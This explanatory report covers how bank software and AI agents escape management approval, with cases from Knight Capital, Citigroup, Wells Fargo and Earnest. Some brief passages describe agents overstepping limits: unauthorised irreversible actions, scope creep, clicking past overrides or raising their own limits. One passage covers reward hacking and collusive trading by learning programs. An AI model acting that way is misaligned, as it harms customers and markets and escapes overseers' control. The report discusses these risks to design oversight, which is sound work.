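# Automated decisions without management approval in banks: cases, risks and human oversight rules

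## How a bank approves decisions, and how software can escape that approval

Banks use software to grant loans, place trades and calculate the capital they must hold, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Some of this software follows fixed rules written by a programmer, and some is artificial intelligence (AI), which infers from data how to turn an input into a prediction or a decision. An AI agent also plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as databases and payment systems, with limited human involvement. Whatever the technology, what it does should have management approval, which is a recorded decision by someone with the right authority, either on a single action or on the system and rules that will produce many actions. If that approval is missing or only a formality, a bank can take on more risk than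 its board agreed to accept, and the board may not find out until the bank loses money.

### The chain of control

Approval starts with the board of directors, which decides how much risk the bank should take. The Financial Stability Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) define risk appetite as the total level and types of risk an institution is willing to take to carry out its business plan. Risk appetite must stay within risk capacity, which is the most risk the bank can take before it breaches its capital, liquidity and other obligations.

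The chief executive, the chief risk officer and the chief financial officer then divide the total into risk limits for business lines, subsidiaries and kinds of risk. Management also grants delegated authority, the power to decide up to a stated limit. Business units lend and trade within these bounds, and the board receives reports on what they have done. Appetite, limits, delegated authority, monitoring and reporting together form the firm-wide risk framework, which many banks call enterprise risk management.

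Three groups of staff, known in banking as the three lines of defence, safeguard the chain of approval. The Basel Committee, an international committee of bank supervisors, also uses the term in its *Corporate governance principles for banks*. Business units are the first line and answer for the risks they take. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they challenge the business units and measure exposures independently. Internal audit, the third line, checks both, including whether anyone noticed and reported a breach of a limit.

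In a hypothetical example, a bakery asks a bank for a $400,000 loan. The bank's board has set how much the bank may lose on business lending in a bad year. Management has therefore capped total loans to small firms at $2 billion, and lets branch lenders approve loans of up to $250,000 and regional credit officers up to $1 million. The branch lender collects the bakery's accounts and writes up the case, but cannot approve a loan that large. A regional credit officer reads the file and approves the loan by signing the file. Risk staff add the loan to the small-firm total and compare the total with the cap. Months later, auditors check a sample of files to see whether the right people signed. They also check whether risk staff gave warning when the total came close to $2 billion.

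A trade, by contrast, is approved in advance. A trader on the same bank's bond desk can buy $30 million of government bonds in a few seconds without anyone's signature, because the head of trading and the risk department have already agreed a mandate for the desk. The mandate sets which securities the desk may buy, how large a position it may hold, and how much it may lose in a day before it must stop. Risk staff calculate the position themselves instead of relying on the trader's figures. A serious breach goes to the chief risk officer and, if it threatens the bank, to the board.

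### Approving a decision and approving a system

Automated decisions are almost always approved the way the head of trading approved an arrangement for thousands of trades, not the way the credit officer approved one loan. A manager approves the system, which then makes decisions that no manager sees. This is lawful and normal, though the law attaches conditions that differ by country and type of decision. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (consultation draft, June 2026) describes several banks whose models approve or decline requests for new credit or higher credit lines, particularly on credit cards and car loans. A bank with a million card customers could hardly have a manager review every request. A complaint about an automated decision therefore has to be that no manager's approval of the system properly covers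 it, not just that no manager approved the decision itself.

To approve a system, a bank must at least decide what the system is for, which customers or markets it may deal with, which version will run, how large its decisions may be and who is accountable for it. The Financial Stability Board describes an arrangement in which the business unit assesses the controls and the importance of the use, risk staff separately assess matters such as data quality and model performance, and auditors provide independent assurance. The people who test the system must be separate from those who build it.

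They must also be able to refuse approval. The same draft describes a large international bank that built a machine-learning model for its trading business, expecting it to beat the existing model, which used no AI. Tests showed that the new model did not consistently perform better and that its training data did not represent the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

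Approving a system is weaker than approving a single decision because it relies on a forecast. A credit officer who approves a loan to a bakery knows the bakery, but a manager who approves a lending model knows only how it performed in tests and must infer that it will treat next year's applicants acceptably. That inference holds only while the bank runs the same software it tested, uses it for the purpose it was tested for, and keeps checking the overall results.

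### Four levels of authority

A bank can use software without giving it the power to decide. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, distinguishes four levels of authority that an institution can give a system. Han's examples include lending and trading but not capital management, though the same scale can be applied there fairly easily.

| Level | Lending | Trading | Capital management |
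|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | Retrieves an applicant's credit data | Retrieves market data | Collects the bank's exposures in one report |
| Recommend | Recommends loan terms | Proposes trades | Proposes how much capital to hold against a portfolio |
| Act with approval | Issues terms that a credit officer has approved | Submits orders that a trader has approved | Moves capital to a subsidiary once the treasurer has signed |
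| Act alone | Approves, denies or prices the loan | Executes trades and adapts them to the market | Recalculates required capital each night and resets the desks' limits |

A bank can use the same model at any of these levels, but Han points out that how much the bank must be able to prove afterwards depends on the level. A credit officer can explain a refusal if the system only summarised the bakery's file, but if the system itself refused the loan, the explanation has to come from records of what the system did.

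Real uses do not always fit into one row. The Financial Stability Board describes a medium-sized bank whose AI assistant extracts figures from the accounts of small and medium-sized firms and drafts credit proposals, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. Credit approvers still make the decisions, but the tool extracted financial data with a little over 80% accuracy, so an approver who relies on the draft may be using some wrong numbers. At another bank, an agent looks for new patterns of fraud and proposes rules for detecting them, and the bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. For the rule itself, the agent is acting with approval. But once in force, the rule applies to payments that no analyst checks individually, so an analyst who approves one proposal also approves a small automated system.

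### Five ways in which decisions escape approval

A decision can escape approval in five ways, and each breaks the firm-wide risk framework at a different link.

In the simplest case, nobody approved the system. A trading desk may build a pricing model in a spreadsheet and start using it. Or staff may use AI tools without permission, or for purposes nobody has agreed to, which the Financial Stability Board calls shadow AI. Suppose the credit officer pastes the bakery's accounts into a public chatbot and copies its answer into the file. The officer signs the file and has authority to lend up to $1 million, but the bank never authorized or tested the chatbot and does not know it plays a part in lending. The broken link is delegated authority, and the later links fail too, because risk staff cannot monitor a system they don't know about. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off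 the Bank's AI?*, write that many banks cannot produce a current list of where they use AI, sorted by risk. They give no count, and both work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, so this is an informed impression and not a measurement.

A system that the bank has approved may still exceed its mandate. With conventional software, this usually means that someone coded a limit wrongly or used the program for a product it was not built for. An agent can exceed its mandate in more ways because it chooses its own steps. The Financial Stability Board warns that agents can alter their objectives as they interact with their surroundings and take unauthorised actions that may be impossible to reverse. A milder sign is scope creep, as when an agent queries databases that its task does not require. Limits need to be built into the agent's permissions to block such actions, because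 a rule in a policy document or in the agent's prompt blocks nothing by itself. For example, an agent that lacks permission to send payments above $10,000 cannot send one.

Approval can also become outdated. Suppliers may replace the model inside a product without giving the bank adequate notice. Agents also change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts, according to the Financial Stability Board's final text of October 2026, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). Changing the order in which several agents work, or the information each passes to the next, can alter the outcome even when the underlying model stays the same. A model that nobody changes may still go wrong because borrowers or markets no longer behave as they did in the training data, a problem known as model drift.

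Han shows how little it takes. In an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, a routine refresh of the model moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, which was enough to carry it across the cut-off. An auditor with only the refreshed model could not reproduce the original refusal. Han calls the general problem the Verifiability Gap and writes it, in simplified notation, as

$$G = \max(0,\ \rho - V)$$

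where $\rho$ is the verification that a decision requires, given the authority behind it, and $V$ is the verification that the bank's retained evidence can still support. The more authority a system has, the larger $\rho$ becomes; each unrecorded change reduces $V$. Han concludes that a bank must renew its authorisation whenever the model, the arrangement of agents or the retained evidence changes materially. The difficulty lies in "materially". A bank that repeated the full approval after every small update would soon be signing out of habit, yet a shift of 0.0092 looks trivial to everyone except the applicant at the cut-off. The link that breaks in all these cases is monitoring: staff may watch the system's results closely and never ask whether it is still the system that the bank approved.

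Decisions that are each within their limits can still add up to more than the bank allows. If the invented bank lets a model grant loans of up to $50,000 to small firms, 50,000 loans at the maximum come to $2.5 billion, half a billion over the ceiling. Software makes this easier because it can grant many loans before the next monthly report shows the total.

There is a subtler version in which even the dollar total stays below the ceiling. Let each of $n$ loans have losses with standard deviation $\sigma$ (the usual measure of how far losses stray from their average), and let $\rho_c$ be the correlation between the losses on any two loans. The standard deviation of the total loss is then

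$$\sigma\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho_c}$$

For 100 loans with $\sigma$ = $10,000, this comes to $100,000 if losses are independent and about $554,000 if the correlation is 0.3, so the risk is more than five times as large for the same amount lent. Using one model to decide all the loans can raise the correlation, because any flaw in it affects every borrower of the same type at once, whereas a hundred loan officers will tend to make different mistakes. The Financial Stability Board's 2013 principles already called for banks to consider how risks within and across business lines compound one another when setting limits. The failure here is in aggregation, the step in reporting that combines many separate exposures into one figure for the bank.

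Finally, a person may approve a machine's output without checking or challenging it. This can happen because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or because the reviewer has a long queue of cases. It is hard to detect from the records, which contain a name, a date and a decision, just as they would after a careful review. The Financial Stability Board suggests that banks investigate reviewers who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without modification. That is a sensible first step, but a careful reviewer of a very good system would also approve nearly everything. To distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones, a bank needs cases in which it already knows that the recommendation is wrong.

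### Forms of human oversight

Banks can keep people involved in automated decisions in several ways, which guard against different failures. Under a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. The Financial Stability Board considers this suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. The arrangement can stop a system that exceeds its mandate if the reviewer checks each decision carefully, but a reviewer who sees one loan at a time will not notice that total lending has grown too large.

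Under a human-on-the-loop arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. This suits fast or numerous decisions, but the system may act many times before the person intervenes. Real-time monitoring of agents also becomes impractical as their number grows, so some banks may use other AI systems to raise alerts for people to respond to. Human-in-command is the broadest form of oversight. People decide how much autonomy a system gets and set its boundaries, which is close to what approving a system means.

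An approval trigger is a condition set in advance, such as an amount or an unusual request, that makes an otherwise autonomous agent stop and ask a person for approval. The Financial Stability Board's final guidance calls for clear triggers based on risk, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. If the trigger is $10,000 per payment, an agent can send a hundred payments of $9,900 without asking, so a bank that wants to control the total also needs a trigger on the running sum.

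A kill switch shuts a system down completely or reduces what it can do by handing its work back to people in stages. Duffus and May argue that it works only if a named person has the authority to use it and the bank has decided beforehand which conditions call for it. The bank also needs a tested way to carry on without the system, or managers will hesitate to switch off a faulty model that all lending depends on. They cite a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US banking professionals, in which about 72% named either kill-switch procedures or the reporting of AI failures to regulators as the area where they felt least prepared. Even a well-run kill switch only prevents further decisions, so the loans already granted and positions already taken stay on the bank's books until someone deals with them.

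## Trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

A trading mandate protects a firm only if something stops the orders that fall outside it. Knight Capital in August 2012 and Citigroup's London brokerage in May 2022 both had limits, yet both sent the market billions of dollars of orders that no manager would have approved. Both failures involved conventional software rather than modern AI. Knight's came from old code, and Citigroup's began with a trader's typing mistake, which a trading algorithm then carried out. Knight was a broker, not a bank, and had no depositors to protect, but its failure matters to banks because large banks own brokers that trade through the same kind of software.

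### Knight Capital: old code on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, partly through an automated router called SMARS. The router split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight later settled with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) without admitting or denying the agency's findings.

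The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to 2003, when Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. A counter added up the shares already traded and stopped Power Peg's child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would send orders without stopping if anything switched it on.

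In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg. To activate the new code, they reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Technicians installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but one technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, so nobody noticed. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

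Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened on 1 August. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. After trading began at 9:30, the faulty code processed 212 customer orders and sent millions of child orders for them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders were complete, but that information never reached the router.

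Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight had no procedure for when its technicians should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss, in the first case the SEC brought under its market access rule (SEC, 2013).

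Knight decided in 2003 to stop using Power Peg. In 2012 it approved new code, but the eighth server ran Power Peg, which no one had approved for use again.

### Why the capital limit could not stop the orders

Knight had a gross position limit of $2 million on its 33 Account, which held trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. The limit counted both shares bought and shares sold. The runaway orders broke it almost immediately. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion by the end. If they had built up at an even pace, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within the first second.

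No person can react that fast, but software can, provided it checks each order before sending it. In its simplest form, a pre-trade limit lets an order through only if

$$E + O + q \le L$$

where $E$ is the exposure from trades already made, $O$ is the value of orders sent but not yet filled, $q$ is the value of the new order and $L$ is the limit. Leaving out $O$ would allow a fast program to send thousands of orders before the first trade is reported back. Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out $O$. The 33 Account's limit had no connection to the router at all, so breaching it had no effect on the next order. Nor did Knight have a limit for the whole firm that could block orders. At the average pace of that morning, even a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the router in under four minutes.

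Knight had a screen called PMON that displayed positions after the trades had happened. Senior staff saw a large position building in the 33 Account when the market opened. But PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also mixed positions from several sources, which made it hard to tell where the new ones came from. A separate control capped the price of orders but not the number of shares, and it did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had.

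Knight already knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. It also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices based on leftover test data. Knight fixed the system involved, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

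### Citigroup: a $58 million trade entered as $444 billion

Citigroup Global Markets Limited, a London subsidiary of the US banking group, trades shares, bonds and derivatives. Two regulators investigated its 2022 trading failure: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in UK markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

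On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a client asked Citigroup to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the exposure, a trader tried to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a tool for working out the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the trade directly into the order system. The system had separate fields for the dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell 349 stocks worth about $444 billion.

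The trader checked the total, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down and the system substituted a price of −1, so the field displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen displayed the true value.

At 8:56 a pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) attributes 65 of them to hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest to soft blocks. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

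The orders passed to CitiSmart, a trading system whose algorithm slices large orders and spreads them over the day. The FCA's figures account for all 349 orders:

| What happened to the orders | Number | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on arrival in CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended by CitiSmart after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
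| Never suspended, until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader cancelled the orders at 9:10. The total was not far larger, in large part because the algorithm was set to trade all day and so released the orders slowly. An index of continental European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

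Monitoring also failed. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts, each about an order worth more than $25 million. Its staff were calling other desks and searching newswires to learn why the market was falling. A second monitoring team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had found the mistake alone, after noticing an exposure figure that looked wrong.

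Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have stopped every order. Citigroup added one in London eleven days after the incident, set at $4 billion as in New York. That limit is almost 70 times the intended trade, so it stops only very large errors, and other controls would have to catch a basket entered at ten times the right size. Citigroup also cut its hard limit on a single stock order from $2 billion to $250 million.

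The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. This was the first time the PRA had enforced its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the barristers' chambers of one of the PRA's advisers in the case.

### Why clicking through a warning is not approval

The Citigroup trade formally had a human in the loop twice, because a person with authority to trade overrode the warnings and then confirmed the order. Yet nobody at Citigroup approved a sale of $444 billion, or of $196 billion.

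The trader lacked the authority to exceed the desk's $100 million basket limit. That limit was only a soft block, which the trader could remove with one click. Such a block is a reminder and does not limit anyone's delegated authority. The trader also never decided to exceed the limit, although the click recorded that decision. The trader had decided to sell $58 million of shares and was dismissing warning boxes to complete the sale.

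Both regulators criticised the design of the pop-up, and the PRA found that traders could easily "click through" it. The only warning about the value of the whole basket was at the bottom of the list, and because price data was missing, it read only that the value could not be found. Traders had also learned from experience to expect false alarms. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits that turned out to matter, and explained that data problems often triggered it. Three months earlier, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate.

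Better design would have helped, but probably not enough. The second box was short and showed the total of $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended trade, and the trader still clicked "OK". It would be safer to send overrides above a certain size to another person with authority to approve them, and to prevent anyone on the desk from releasing the largest orders.

Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders also made about 985 changes to the maximum trade size in a system that quotes prices to clients. The firm's rules required an internal risk council to approve each change, but the traders did not know this, and the council approved none of them. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the limit could not reliably restrain traders who were able to change it without approval.

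In January 2021, technicians switched off some checks in Citigroup's order router that another system already carried out. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. Four months later, the router generated more than a million orders in a single stock, at about 600 a second. Citigroup's monitoring raised no alarm because the bug had disabled the check that would have triggered one, and the exchange noticed the problem first.

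### The rules on trading algorithms

In the United States, brokers with direct market access must follow the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010. They need controls designed to block any order that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital threshold. The controls must also block orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or duplication of other orders. A broker must document these controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

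Knight's review and certification before it failed were superficial. In an assessment that began before brokers had to comply with the rule in July 2011, its compliance staff listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate which stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule. Neither he nor the eight senior employees who had signed similar statements noticed this drafting error. Certification usefully makes one person answerable for the controls, but the quality of the underlying reviews limits what that person can know about them.

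European rules go into more detail on how firms approve algorithms. MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms and markets, has a technical standard for algorithmic trading called RTS 6. According to the FCA's summary of the MiFID II requirements, firms must test every system before use and set trading limits in advance. A person designated by senior management must authorise each deployment or substantial update. Firms must monitor all orders in real time and have a kill function that can immediately cancel every unexecuted order. They must also assess and stress-test their algorithms and controls every year.

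In the United Kingdom, the PRA's supervisory statement SS5/18 of June 2018 adds expectations on governance, the approval of algorithms, testing and deployment, inventories and documentation, and risk management. The PRA expects firms to test their risk controls as well as their algorithms, and to repeat the tests periodically. Citigroup had tested each system separately, but it had not tested how an order with overridden warnings would pass from the trader's screen to the exchange, as the orders did on 2 May.

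In the most recent development, ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, announced a briefing in February 2026 on what national supervisors should look for in pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourced algorithms (ESMA, 2026). The briefing also touches on AI. It is not binding, and firms need not explain departures from it, as the law firm CMS notes in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. Deloitte's *Mind the gaps* traces the briefing to a review that followed a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic countries. Deloitte does not name the firm behind the crash, but it was very likely Citigroup, whose erroneous orders traded on exchanges in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.

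### Which controls would bind an AI agent

A bank would find it difficult to keep an AI agent outside the European rules by having a trader confirm its orders. ESMA considers trading algorithmic if an algorithm determines any single parameter of an order, even where people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*. The rules would therefore cover an agent that picks the price, size or timing of an order, but not one that only summarises company news for a trader. The American rule covers the broker's access to the market, so it should apply whether a person, a fixed program or an agent produced the order.

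Pre-trade limits carry over best to agents. The test $E + O + q \le L$ works the same way however a system arrived at $q$, so a properly connected capital limit would constrain an agent just as it would have constrained Knight's router. This holds only if every order passes through the check and the agent has no permission to change $L$. An agent with the same access as Citigroup's equity derivatives traders could have raised its own limit.

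A kill function needs more adaptation for an agent. Cancelling all unexecuted orders is enough if the program that sent them has stopped, but an agent that is still trying to complete a hedge may send replacement orders. The bank must therefore also cut the agent's access to the market.

Soft warnings are designed for people to read. An agent could read all 711 lines in moments and might well have caught the Citigroup mistake, but it could also press the override button as just another step in its task. For agents, a soft block should therefore become either a hard block or an approval trigger that refers the question to a person.

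Order limits cannot establish whether the trading within them is what the bank wanted. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, call pre-trade and post-trade controls the hard outer boundary on an agent, but argue that these controls cannot detect reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not intend. They cite theoretical work and simulations by Dou and colleagues in which trading programs that learn by trial and error sustained collusive profits without any agreement or instruction to do so. Every order in such a scheme could be normal in size and price, and so fall within the limits.

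Aldridge and Krawciw propose an alarm that compares a system's decisions with the costs that followed and goes off when the relationship between them no longer matches the one the firm validated. It does not need access to the model's internals. They have demonstrated it only on synthetic data, so banks would need to test it before relying on it as a control.

The rules on testing and approval suit AI agents least well. The duty to authorise each "substantial" update does not specify which changes count, and neither does Han's test of material change. If a model retrains itself every month, the bank has to decide every month whether the change qualifies. Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, expects most agents in the near term to work as supervised assistants or within tightly constrained trading modules, which would reduce the problem but not remove it.

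Some lessons from Knight apply almost directly to AI agents. A second technician can check that every server runs the same model, prompt and list of tools, just as one could have compared the eight copies of the router's code. A tool that an agent no longer needs but can still call is similar to the Power Peg code, which Knight left callable for nine years. The bank should withdraw the agent's permission to use such a tool.

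## Lending: Wells Fargo's loan-modification software and Earnest's underwriting model

Citigroup's trader cancelled the mistaken orders 14 minutes after the first warning. Mistakes in lending usually last far longer, because borrowers take months or years to default and applicants who are wrongly turned down rarely find out. Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, used faulty software for about eight years to judge requests for mortgage relief, and hundreds of the people it wrongly refused lost their homes. In 2025, Earnest Operations, a student lender rather than a bank, settled a state's allegations that its underwriting models and staff had treated applicants unfairly. Wells Fargo's software was conventional, and one of the Earnest models that the state called AI began as a simple points system.

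### Wells Fargo: overstated legal fees

A borrower who falls behind on a mortgage can ask for a loan modification, a change to the loan's terms that makes the payments affordable. For many American mortgages, the bank must decide who qualifies by applying the rules of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, of the Federal Housing Administration or, at the time of the Wells Fargo case, of a Treasury relief programme called HAMP. Wells Fargo used a software tool to apply these rules.

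One input was attorneys' fees for a foreclosure, in which a lender takes the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. Wells Fargo's *Form 10-Q* (2018), a quarterly report to investors, attributes the wrong refusals to errors that overstated these fees, including errors in the maximum fees that the rules allowed. The bank used the inflated fees only to work out who qualified for relief, and customers never paid them.

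A hypothetical example shows how overstated fees could lead to a wrongful refusal. Suppose a relief scheme accepts borrowers whose new payment would be at most $1,240 a month, and the bank adds legal fees to the debt before calculating the payment. If the tool overstates the fees by $2,000, the calculated payment on a 40-year loan at 4% interest rises by about $8 a month. For a borrower whose payment should be $1,235, the tool calculates $1,243 and refuses the application. The error is hard to notice because most applicants are further from the limit and get the same decision with or without it.

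Staff treated the tool's output as the decision. Neither the filing nor the regulators' later findings describe anyone recalculating the fees before the bank refused a borrower. If managers approved the tool, they can only have approved it to apply the relief programmes' actual rules, so each refusal of a borrower who met those rules went beyond that approval.

### The correction that failed

According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), Wells Fargo learned of the calculation error in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' ability to get modifications. The bank tried to correct the calculation anyway. In March 2018 it found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers relief. Wells Fargo agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

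According to Wells Fargo's own filing, the first error lasted from April 2010 until the bank corrected it in October 2015. A wider review then found related errors that lasted from March 2010 until the bank introduced new controls on 30 April 2018. These dates suggest that the bank fixed one fault in 2015 but left others in place for another two and a half years. In 2013, it could have found out how many refusals the wrong fees had caused by rerunning those applications with the right fees, provided it had kept the original inputs.

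The known number of affected customers grew with each review. In August 2018 the bank disclosed that it had failed to grant modifications to about 625 customers who qualified and had foreclosed on about 400 of them. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank set aside $8 million for compensation. By November the figures had risen to about 870 customers and 545 foreclosures. In 2022 the CFPB counted about 3,200 mortgage accounts with incorrect outcomes, for which Wells Fargo was paying about $77.2 million, or about $24,000 per account. The CFPB's figure may include types of mistake that the bank's earlier counts left out.

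It is harder to know how many of the foreclosures the software caused. Wells Fargo said in 2018 that there was no clear "cause and effect", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals “Calculation Error” That Affected Customers’ Mortgage Loans* (2018). Some of these borrowers would probably have defaulted even on a modified loan, but the bank denied them the chance to repay one.

In September 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined Wells Fargo $250 million over its whole programme for borrowers in difficulty and for violating an earlier order. The OCC (2021) also restricted the bank from taking over the servicing of certain mortgages from other companies. The OCC's announcement does not mention attorneys' fees, but the failings were similar. Orrick's *OCC issues cease and desist order and $250 million penalty* (2021)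 lists faulty decision tools and a failure to detect and quantify inaccurate modification decisions in time. The OCC's *Consent Order* (2021) also cites inadequate independent risk management and internal audit, the second and third lines of defence. The OCC lifted the 2021 order in March 2025, according to Wells Fargo (2025).

The CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay a $1.7 billion penalty and more than $2 billion in compensation. These totals also cover car loans and deposit accounts (CFPB, 2022). The CFPB also found that between 2013 and 2018 the bank wrongly identified about 190 mortgage borrowers as dead, and so never considered them for relief.

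The other finding involved fraud-detection software that only made recommendations. Until October 2016, it picked out suspect deposit accounts for employees to review. When the bank believed that one deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts, and customers waited at least two weeks on average for their money. More than a million customers are receiving compensation.

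### Earnest: a score that depended on the applicant's college

Earnest makes private student loans and refinances existing ones. In July 2025 it agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The details below are allegations from the settlement, the Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. Earnest denies them, and no court has ruled on them.

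The settlement defines an AI model as any algorithmic program that Earnest used for automated decisions on whether to lend and at what price. That covers Earnest's refinancing model, even though it began as a scorecard for which people chose the variables and their weights. Earnest allegedly designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If so, the newer model could repeat any flaws in those decisions.

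Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing score included the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's measure of the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Two graduates with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores because their former classmates had repaid differently. The Attorney General alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points this way. Lawyers call it disparate impact when a rule that doesn't mention race still disadvantages one racial group. Earnest allegedly had no firm procedure for checking whether the variables its staff picked helped to predict repayment, though a college's default rate may well do so.

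Earnest also used what it called knockout rules, which automatically rejected applicants who failed a fixed condition. Until June 2023, one rule rejected anyone who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident (green card holder) before Earnest had assessed whether they could repay. In this case the software worked as Earnest intended, and the complaint was about the rule itself.

### Overrides, missing tests and invented reasons

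Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, ordinary underwriters could override the model on approvals and interest rates until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no guidance on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm could get a discount even if the score called for a higher rate, and some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes. Internal messages show that some underwriters were unsure what to decide and some staff worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments.

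Earnest's staff overruled its underwriting model without management approval, and the company had no set practice for recording these decisions. A lender that lets staff overrule a model needs to limit and record their decisions as well as the model's. Researchers have compared human and automated lending in experiments, but without consistent records Earnest would have struggled to compare the two on its own loans.

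The Attorney General alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact and never checked its underwriters' decisions for fair-lending problems. Earnest's rules required its compliance officer to receive written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair-lending policy, but the officer never received any. Like Citigroup's internal risk council, this approval step did not operate in practice.

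Earnest also gave some refused applicants the wrong reasons, although American lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal. Its employees chose reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the educational variables the models used. If the true reason was missing, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. This model sometimes failed to produce one, and an employee then had to explain the refusal without being able to see why the underwriting model had refused the applicant.

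Such records can also mislead the lender. If staff enter "insufficient income" when the real reason for a refusal was the applicant's college, a later count of refusals by reason will make the college variable look harmless.

### What Earnest agreed to change

Earnest may no longer use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in its models, and it had to drop the immigration rule. It must set up an algorithmic oversight team with a named chair, give staff a way to report concerns about bias without reprisal, and place controls on overrides. It must also keep its credit models interpretable so that it can give accurate reasons for refusals. Earnest reports to the Attorney General after an initial review and any corrections, then annually for three years.

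Earnest's settlement specifies more precisely than most rules when a model's approval becomes outdated. Earnest must test its models for fair lending every year and decide which events require an extra test. The settlement's examples include a new model, a credible employee complaint and any model update, not only a "substantial" or "material" one. A lender that updates its models often would have to automate much of this testing to keep up.

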